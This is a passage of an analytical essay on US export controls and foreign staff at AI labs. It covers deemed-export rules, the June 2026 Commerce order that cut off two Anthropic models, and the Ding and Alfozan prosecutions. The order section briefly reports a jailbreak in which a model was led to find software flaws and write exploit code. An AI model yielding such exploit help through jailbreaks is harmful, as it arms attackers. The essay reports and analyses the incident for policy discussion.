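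The rule treated foreign staff much more leniently. Companies with headquarters in the United States or one of the allied countries needed no licence for deemed exports to their "permanent regular employees". A Chinese citizen with a permanent job at OpenAI could have worked on the weights in San Francisco without a licence, although sending the same weights to Beijing would almost certainly have been forbidden. Contractors and visiting researchers seem to have fallen outside the exclusion. In the only general rule it has ever made about frontier weights, BIS in effect trusted American and allied companies to supervise their permanent staff, whatever their nationality.

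The AI Diffusion Rule never had much practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with its main licence requirements, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS formally removed 4E091 and most of the rest, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the BIS rule that made the change, states that the government had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, but the removal is already in force.

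No entry on the control list now covers frontier model weights as such. Unless another restriction applies, a foreign employee can read them without a licence, whether or not the job is permanent. Commerce can still impose a licence requirement on a particular company by letter, as it did in June, and it still restricts exports to certain organisations and for certain military uses. The new controls in the November rule concern chips and depend largely on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so they could apply to an American engineer at a Chinese lab but would not apply to a Chinese engineer at an American one.

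### The arms rules

Most work at an AI lab falls outside the ITAR, which apply to items on the US Munitions List and the technical data for them. The risk arises when a lab tests whether its model can help design weapons, because the lab may not know beforehand whether the model's answer will contain controlled military data.

When it does, the rules are stricter. With limited exemptions, an employer needs State Department approval to release the data to any foreign person, and there is no long list of friendly countries whose citizens can see it freely. The definition of a foreign person is much the same as under the EAR, so permanent residents and refugees are again exempt.

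The State Department's rules, the ITAR, also count past citizenships. They treat a release as an export to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, or holds permanent residency, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a site that republishes US regulations. If someone was born a Chinese citizen and is now a citizen of Canada only, a release to them is an export to Canada under the EAR, but to both Canada and China under the ITAR.

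That difference can decide whether a licence is granted, because the State Department has a policy of denying licences for China. Just Security suggests that labs may have to exclude Chinese nationals from some tests designed to draw out weapons-related answers, such as certain chemical and biological evaluations, but not from working with models in general.

Section 126.18 of the ITAR takes a more individual approach and does not rule anyone out by nationality alone. It lets some foreign companies and governments already approved to receive unclassified defence items share them with employees from third countries. The employees must either hold a security clearance from the host government or pass a screening for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, including China. These contacts include regular travel to those countries, continuing business ties there and contact with their agents.

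Screening staff by their contacts comes much closer to testing whether a foreign government could pressure someone than a passport check does. The US government has accepted this screening for foreign companies abroad, such as a British defence contractor with a French engineer in Bristol, but it keeps a stricter rule for American employers at home, such as a lab with a Chinese engineer in San Francisco.

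### Five employees and one chip design

Suppose a lab in California is designing its own chip and wants to show five employees some technology that BIS controls for national security reasons. The technology requires a licence for export to China or India, but not to Canada. The Chinese, Indian and Canadian employees are on temporary work visas, and none of them has citizenship or permanent residence anywhere else. The last column shows what would happen if the same five people needed unclassified weapons data instead.

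| Employee | Chip technology under the EAR | Weapons data under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen, work visa | Licence needed | Approval needed, normally refused |
| Indian citizen, work visa | Licence needed unless an exception applies | Approval needed |
| Saudi citizen, permanent resident | No licence | No approval needed |
| Canadian citizen, work visa | No licence | Approval needed |
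| Refugee | No licence | No approval needed |

The Chinese employee is the clearest case. The lab has to apply to BIS for a license and keep the employee away from the design until BIS answers.

The Indian employee might not have to wait, because India has been among the countries eligible for an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization since 2018. If the exception covers this technology, the lab can go ahead once it has collected the required signed statement. By using an exception, the lab certifies that it has met all the conditions, so it is responsible for any mistake.

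The lab needs no licence for the Saudi employee, because the employee has a green card. If the employee had a work visa instead, the lab would have to check the rules for Saudi Arabia. The Canadian is a foreign person, so a release to the Canadian is a deemed export, but it needs no licence. The refugee is exempt whatever country they fled, even Iran or China.

### The duty not to discriminate

Giving sensitive work only to American citizens to avoid export restrictions can be illegal. Section 1324b of Title 8 of the US Code forbids employers with more than three employees to discriminate by citizenship status in hiring, firing or recruitment against citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and most permanent residents. The section makes an exception where a law, regulation or government contract requires such discrimination, but export law rarely requires it because it treats these groups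 almost exactly as it treats citizens.

The two laws are largely consistent because the EAR borrow their definition of a protected individual from section 1324b. However, a permanent resident who fails to apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible generally loses protection against citizenship discrimination while still being allowed to see controlled technology without a licence.

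Section 1324b does not protect people on work visas from citizenship discrimination, so a lab may generally decline to hire someone because it would need an export licence for them. But section 1324b bans national origin discrimination at firms with 4 to 14 employees, and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans it at larger ones, including against visa holders. A lab that refused to hire anyone "from China" would also turn away Americans born there, for whom it would never need a licence.

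In April 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a Justice Department case about how it checked new employees. The department found that the company had combined its export checks with the separate process of confirming that people had permission to work, and so had required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment. The company did not need the passports for its export checks, because a green card would have shown that these employees needed no export licence. General Motors also agreed to separate the two processes.

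The penalties help explain why employers make this mistake. A wilful export violation can lead to a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. Fines for discrimination are usually far smaller, and an applicant who is denied an interview may not find out why. Enforcement has been uneven. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had used export law as an excuse to turn away refugees and people with asylum. SpaceX denied this, and the department dropped the case in 2025.

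### Britain and the European Union

Britain has no general deemed-export rule. A company needs a licence to send controlled technology abroad, but it can usually share it with a foreign colleague in Britain without one. The main exception is when the company knows, or the government has told it, that the technology is meant for weapons of mass destruction outside the country.

Britain instead checks some researchers before they arrive. Under its Academic Technology Approval Scheme, many foreigners need a government certificate before they can get a visa for postgraduate study or research in sensitive subjects, including artificial intelligence. Citizens of the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan and a few other countries are exempt. Britain also sorts people by nationality, but it checks them once, by field of research, rather than for each technology.

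The European Union's 2021 regulation on dual-use items also controls technology that leaves the EU, but it has no general licence requirement for foreign employees inside the EU. It restricts technical help to residents of non-EU countries who are in the EU temporarily, if the help is for certain military uses or weapons of mass destruction. This restriction depends on where people live and what they will do with the knowledge, not on their citizenship.

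Member states can add their own checks. The French government can declare a sensitive laboratory a restricted zone, where everyone, including French citizens, needs official approval to work. If the Californian lab moved its chip project and its five employees to Paris, it would probably need no export licence to show any of them a design that originated in France. But if the project were in a restricted zone, the lab would need approval for all five employees and their French manager.

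## The June 2026 order that cut foreign nationals off two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two AI models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. The requirement applied to foreign persons everywhere, without the usual distinctions between countries.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considered better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against such use. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

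A week before the release, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. It provided for a scheme that let developers show the government new models up to 30 days before release. The scheme was voluntary, so it gave officials no power to stop a release.

On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House that users could get round Fable 5's safeguards, a practice known as jailbreaking. Jassy, whose company is an investor in Anthropic, was answering a government request for feedback, according to a source quoted in Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Over the next day, senior officials including the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, held tense calls with Dario Amodei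 and tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for specified exports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic must apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night.

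### Two accounts of Anthropic's conduct

Officials blamed Anthropic's response to the jailbreak at least as much as the jailbreak itself. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the company refused when the administration asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He also said the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic put its consumer product ahead of safety, according to Rozenshtein's summary in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official spoke of the company's "recklessness".

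Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks, and several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

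Both accounts could be largely true. If Anthropic's tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they could not get elsewhere. But officials had to decide on 12 June how to respond to a fresh warning from one of the company's own investors, and Anthropic did not publish those results until 30 June. Neither of Anthropic's statements mentions a request to withdraw the model, so they leave Sacks's main accusation unanswered.

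The government's case for urgency is also weak. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (S&P Global, 2026). According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, though the researchers may have reached that view only after the order.

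More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government on 14 June to lift the restrictions. They argued that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order took a useful tool away from defenders, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026).

### How the order reached Anthropic's own employees

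Lutnick's letter covered deemed exports, so giving a foreign person access inside the United States also required a licence. Anthropic needed one for a researcher on a work visa in San Francisco, just as it did for a customer in Shanghai.

Anthropic and most news reports described the order as a ban on "foreign nationals". Lutnick used the narrower legal term "foreign person", which excludes permanent residents, so a Chinese researcher with a green card could lawfully have kept using both models. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* suggested that the same rule at other labs might make it illegal to develop frontier models at all, because so many foreigners work on them. But a lab could have kept its permanent residents at work, although losing everyone on a visa would still have hurt it badly.

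The letter had no exception for the people who had built the models, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule had exempted permanent employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that barring foreign staff from the weights might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Anthropic did not say in either statement how many employees lost access, or whether their absence slowed the repair.

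### Why Anthropic shut out Americans too

The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify its customers' nationality in real time. An employer, by contrast, can sort its own staff by legal status because it has already checked their permission to work.

Anthropic could not have identified foreign nationals by their location, since a Canadian student in Boston connects from the same place as an American one. Many requests also reach Anthropic through other companies' software. As the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a customer might have built the model into an internal tool or an automated agent that its foreign employees use indirectly. If an accounting firm in Ohio had done so, Anthropic would see a request from the firm's account but would not know whether it came from an American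 partner, a Brazilian trainee or a program running overnight.

Even a perfect nationality check might not have been enough to comply, because the letter also covered exports to any destination. An American citizen using Fable 5 in Berlin seems to have needed a licence too.

### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the 2018 statute behind the export rules, lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

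The department often sends letters like this one. It has used them to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, usually in deals with particular buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Lutnick's letter was new in restricting access to AI models and in applying the restriction to foreign nationals.

**The model as the controlled item.** The AI Diffusion Rule had covered a model's weights. The June letter covered the models themselves, apparently for the first time, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Controlled technology has to be information needed for some other item, and Lutnick did not identify any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was needed. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers might qualify, such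 as instructions for using controlled software in a cyberattack. But that theory would cover only certain answers, so a conversation in which a Canadian asks for help with a CV would not be an export.

The letter treated remote access as an export, departing from BIS's long-standing view that remote use of software is not one. BIS had set out that view in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. As Mayer Brown notes, the bill implies that BIS did not already have that power.

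The government's best reply may be that people with access to a model can use it to make a copy. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a second model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument unconvincing, because a programmer can also work backwards from a compiled program to its source code, yet compiled programs fall outside the deemed-export rule. The comparison is less reassuring if Chinese firms are distilling American models on an industrial scale, as the White House science adviser alleged in April. But that would be a reason to restrict bulk use, which is a small part of what the letter covered.

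Lutnick's letter applied equally to every foreign person in every country, including Canadians and Britons, whereas Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds. Covering every country might stop a Chinese agent from using a Canadian's account, but export law offers no remedy if the agent borrows an American's.

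The department's legal argument was strongest against Anthropic's own foreign staff, whom nobody had accused of any part in the jailbreak. A customer receives only the model's answers, but an employee who handles the weights has the technology itself. Both Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay treat this as the clearest fit for export controls.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked the Commerce Department whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817, and whether unrestricted models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler confirmed in July that there had been no interagency review and said that "is-informed" letters do not require one. His reply answers the question for section 744.22, but not obviously for section 4817.

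### The exemptions and the withdrawal

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that, under a second letter, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, to their foreign employees or to its own. The exemption covered Anthropic's foreign employees regardless of nationality. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff could use Mythos 5 without a licence but still needed one for Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

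On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new BIS evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the model. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government early access to its most capable new models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. None of these published commitments concerned whom Anthropic employs or how it screens its staff. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

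### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

One of Anthropic's customers sued over the June order, though Anthropic itself did not. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software and has employees in Canada, filed a complaint in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform", as quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

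Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers under ECRA. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions to keep ideas moving across borders. The second argument looks weaker because the protection comes from a different statute than the one Lutnick cited.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so the court never decided whether using a model remotely is an export. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

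### The idea of barring foreign employees at every lab

The order alarmed other labs partly because officials had reportedly considered a broader restriction. Just Security, summarising reporting by The Information, says that before June administration officials had floated barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models. Industry opposition reportedly kept the idea out of the 2 June executive order. The Information's headline was *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*.

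OpenAI was among the opponents. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff on the weekend after the letter that the company had argued forcefully to the government that America's lead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), which also relied on The Information, reported that Kwon called the situation hard to read.

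These accounts are one outlet's reporting on private discussions. They do not identify the officials, or make clear whether the bar would have covered permanent residents or how close it came to being adopted. They are still the best evidence that some officials saw foreign staff as a problem separate from any jailbreak.

### Export controls as a threat

The administration soon limited new models in another way. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would release its GPT-5.6 models first to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI objected to this becoming the normal procedure. By mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

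Officials presented export controls as the penalty for refusing to cooperate. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had named Anthropic's foreign staff as a risk in March, agreed in an interview that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. According to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026), Michael cited earlier limits on encryption exports and on foreigners' use of certain technologies, and said Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back its model.

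That defence has little to do with foreign employees. Michael described a way to make companies obey, and it would work just as well on a lab whose staff posed no risk, as long as the lab had foreign customers.

Kessler expected the government to write more rules on releases of frontier models. The export rule BIS issued in November concerned remote access to chips and left open whether remote access to a model is an export.

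### Staffing risk or misuse risk

Fear of misuse explains the order much better than distrust of foreign staff does. The order followed a report about what outsiders could make Fable 5 do, and Lutnick withdrew the order after Anthropic improved the filter on outsiders' requests. If officials had feared that foreign researchers would steal or sabotage the models, they probably would not have given all of Anthropic's foreign staff access again to Mythos 5, the less protected version, while foreign customers still needed a licence for Fable 5.

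Officials probably restricted access by nationality because export law was the quickest power available. They had spent a day trying to get Fable 5 withdrawn, but the executive order did not let them require it. Export law let them act immediately, but only against exports and foreign persons. They probably welcomed the worldwide shutdown, since they had wanted the whole model withdrawn, even though the letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans at home.

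A nationality rule makes some sense as a measure against misuse, because Chinese and Russian intelligence services are among the most likely attackers. But it would have cut off a British hospital's security team while leaving an American criminal free to use Fable 5. The later arrangement for GPT-5.6 suggests that officials did not need to distinguish users by nationality, since they could choose directly which organisations to approve once a lab cooperated.

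The letter may have covered foreign staff deliberately. An industry-wide bar had already been proposed, officials who wanted foreign staff kept away from frontier models may have been content to see them included, and BIS knew from the AI Diffusion Rule how to write an exemption for employees. But the letter was drafted within hours, and nobody may have thought about them. Either way, foreign employees at Anthropic lost access to their company's models for two weeks over a problem unrelated to their conduct.

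## Two prosecutions of engineers, at Google and OpenAI

Neither the Pentagon nor the Commerce Department accused any particular Anthropic employee of wrongdoing, but federal prosecutors in San Francisco have charged two engineers who worked at other companies. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who had worked at Google, of stealing AI trade secrets and of economic espionage, but in August the judge overturned the espionage convictions. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who worked at OpenAI, is awaiting trial on a charge of bugging a conference room.

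### What Ding took from Google

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and wrote software that helped graphics chips (GPUs) run efficiently in the data centres where Google trains its models. He uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account at intervals from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to the first indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024).

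The jury found that Ding stole secrets about Google's GPU systems, the chips it designs for itself (TPUs), a network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The first indictment lists designs for versions 4 and 6 of the TPU. Google did not announce version 6 until May 2024, a year after the uploads ended.

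The seven categories of secrets in the case did not include model weights. A company with these files would still have had to train its own model, but it could have learned a lot about building the computers for training.

The government's count of the files rose from more than 500 in the first indictment to more than 1,000 in the second, which the department announced in *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National In Relation To Alleged Plan To Steal*. By a hearing in June 2026, the count was 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. The announcement of the verdict mentions only "more than two thousand pages" that contained trade secrets, so much of the rest was probably confidential but not among the trade secrets charged.

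### How he got past Google's controls

Google had many of the controls that security specialists recommend. It restricted sensitive files to staff who needed them for their work, logged what employees did on its network, and ran software to detect confidential data leaving it. It also limited network access for anyone travelling in China, North Korea or Iran.

Ding needed the files for his work, so the first control did not stop him. He got round the monitoring software without any special technical skill, by copying text into the Notes application on his company laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those.

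Google's network history showed the uploads, but nobody there discovered them for 19 months after the first. On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files, to a second personal account, and Google noticed. He told an investigator on 8 December that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. He also signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and did not mention the earlier uploads.

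Google seems to have taken his word for it. Later that month Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer. The department says he did this less than two weeks before he resigned, and he sent his resignation on 26 December, so it must have been after the interview.

By then Ding had booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. On 29 December Google learned that he had presented his own company to investors in Beijing the month before. It locked his laptop, checked the network history and found the uploads. Its staff also watched footage from the entrance to his building, which showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge on days when Ding was in China. The FBI searched for evidence on 6 January and arrested him in March.

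The story of the badge comes from the prosecution, which also told it to the jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The jury could convict him of theft without deciding whether the story was true.

An American with Ding's job could have used the same method. Ding's connections in China mattered more to his motive and to how Google found out.

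### Two companies and a talent plan

About three weeks after the first upload, the chief executive of a Chinese start-up called Rongshu emailed Ding about a job as its chief technology officer. The pay was 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and stock. Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and joined meetings there to raise money for Rongshu. Investors heard that he owned 20 percent of Rongshu's stock, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*.

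By the end of May 2023 Ding had founded a second company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to sell software for managing large clusters of AI chips. A Chinese start-up programme called MiraclePlus invested in return for a 7 percent stake. Ding sent Zhisuan's chat group a document that mentioned the company's experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He never told Google about either company.

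Ding's connection to the Chinese state came later, in late 2023, when he applied to a government-sponsored talent plan in Shanghai that offered support to people who brought technical skills to China. He wrote that he would help the country match the international level in computing infrastructure. Prosecutors also presented evidence that he meant to work with two entities controlled by the Chinese government.

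On this evidence, Ding sought the state's support himself. Prosecutors did not need to show that any official had recruited or pressured him, and their published account describes no such approach. The case illustrates how China's subsidies can make it attractive to take American technology there, but it is a poor example of the Pentagon's theory about Anthropic, in which Beijing uses its intelligence law to force Chinese citizens to help.

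### Why the judge overturned the espionage convictions

Economic espionage and theft of trade secrets are separate crimes under US law. For economic espionage, the thief must intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or something it controls. For theft of trade secrets, the thief need only intend to benefit someone other than the owner and know that this will harm the owner. The maximum prison sentence is 15 years for each count of economic espionage and 10 years for each count of theft of trade secrets.

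Ding argued before the trial that he could not have committed espionage because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Courthouse News reported that Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument because the statute does not require that a government be involved. But in April 2025 the judge said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had concerned a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

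At the trial, Ding's lawyers said he had followed a common path in Silicon Valley by planning his own company while still working at a big one. According to The Wire China, they described the files as personal notes to help him remember his work, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the secrets to anybody. In closing, the defence argued that the documents did not meet the definition of a trade secret, Bloomberg Government reported in *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*. On 29 January 2026 the jury took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts. An FBI assistant director said that Ding had stolen the technology "on behalf of China's government".

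Chhabria did not think prosecutors had proved that. On 20 August he acquitted Ding of the seven espionage counts and upheld the seven theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

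Chhabria's questions at the June hearing show that the dates troubled him most. Prosecutors had told the jury that Ding committed the theft between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that he wanted to work with state entities came from September and October 2023. Chhabria did not see how a jury could be sure of Ding's intentions in April from what he did in the autumn. Prosecutors replied that Ding had planned from the start to make his company succeed by working with the government. They also pointed to the download in December, when he plainly had such plans, but Chhabria said they had not presented it to the jury as a theft.

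The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* concludes that without the espionage counts this is a theft case, "serious but ordinary". That is right about the law, but it may understate the danger. If Ding had reached Beijing with the files and won the contracts he wanted, the Chinese government would have benefited, whether or not he had thought about that benefit in April.

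### Ding's sentence and the appeals

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Miller also reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports it as $25,000.

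The missing day could matter to a foreign national. Immigration law generally counts theft as an aggravated felony if the sentence is at least a year, and an aggravated felony makes deportation very hard to avoid. We can only guess whether Chhabria had this in mind.

Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage counts reinstated. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's AI progress had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to WGAU's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

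### The recorder at OpenAI

The case against Alfozan is at a much earlier stage, and no jury has heard the evidence. Alfozan, 35, had worked as an engineer on OpenAI's product team since July 2025. Around 30 September 2026, staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Somebody had hidden it in toilet paper, and OpenAI worked out that it had been there since about 28 September. The device's contents were encrypted.

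The evidence against Alfozan in the criminal complaint is fairly detailed. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises it from the Justice Department's announcement:

- Cameras showed Alfozan near the room on several dates before the discovery, although he had no permission to enter it or attend meetings there.
- Before 28 September he had used a workplace tool to ask about the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. The complaint also cites questions to a chatbot about building a recorder.
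- On 5 October, when OpenAI already had the device, he went into the room and appeared to look behind the television.
- The same day he left a bag in another room. Security staff opened it and found his wallet, his ID and a second, similar recorder.

If prosecutors can prove these facts, he will struggle to give an innocent explanation for them. But they are evidence about who planted the recorder, and none of them involves Saudi Arabia.

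OpenAI dismissed Alfozan on 9 October, and the authorities arrested him the same day. The only charge is using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison and a fine of $250,000. Prosecutors can prove it without showing whom the recordings were for. Executives' private conversations could interest a competitor or an investor as well as a foreign government.

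OpenAI said it had seen no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's report on the arrest. That fits the accusation, because a microphone in a meeting room would pick up plans and casual conversation, and perhaps something useful to a later thief, but not the weights.

### The alleged Saudi connection

Prosecutors first raised Alfozan's links to Saudi Arabia to argue that he would flee. In a memo asking the court to keep him in jail, they alleged contacts with a Saudi royal and said he had booked one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia, through Istanbul, for himself, his wife and their baby son. The flight was to leave on 12 October, three days after his arrest.

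Alfozan's wife and son left without him soon afterwards. Prosecutors said the Saudi government had paid for their original tickets and that, after the airline cancelled the flight, a member of the Saudi military booked them business-class seats on a flight to Qatar. Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, said the man was the wife's brother-in-law, and that she left because of a visa problem and planned to come back to support her husband. These claims appear in 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a Wall Street Journal report.

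How much a royal contact matters depends on which royal it was and what they discussed. The Saudi royal family has thousands of members, who hold many senior posts in government and business. A series of messages with an intelligence chief would be alarming, but an acquaintance with a minor prince who invests in technology would not.

On 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan to stay in custody (EconoTimes, *Judge Keeps Former OpenAI Engineer Alfozan in Custody in Recorder Case*, 2026). Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November, and his trial will start on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January*, 2026).

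Prosecutors later added allegations that Alfozan had recorded meetings, uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, and that he was affiliated with the Saudi government (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*).

Rizk asked again for Alfozan's release. In his motion, he said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets, and he called the idea that Alfozan was an unregistered Saudi agent "speculation". Prosecutors replied that Rizk had no basis for assuming their investigation was complete. On 24 November Tse allowed Alfozan to leave jail on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

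That decision was about whether he would come back for trial, so it does not settle the Saudi theory. But by then Alfozan had been under investigation for almost two months, and prosecutors had not charged him with acting for a foreign government or stealing trade secrets.

### Alfozan's permanent residence

The Washington Post reported on 15 October that Alfozan was a permanent resident of the United States. In its announcement, the Justice Department calls him a national of Saudi Arabia, which does not confirm the report because a Saudi national could also be on a temporary visa.

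If the Post is right, Alfozan was not a "foreign person" under US export law, so OpenAI could have shown him controlled technology without a licence, and the June order would not have affected him if he had worked at Anthropic. Officials could write a stricter rule covering all foreign nationals, but they would have to abandon the definition that export law has used for decades.

Export rules would have done little to prevent this alleged crime, because OpenAI had never given Alfozan access to that room or its meetings.

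Ding's immigration status is less clear. The Justice Department describes him as a Chinese national living in Newark, California, which is consistent with either a visa or a green card. The Commerce Department took part in the investigation, but neither indictment charged an export violation. If Google needed a licence to show Ding its chip designs, that licence would have allowed him to read the files he later copied.

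### An American engineer who took Google's secrets to Uber

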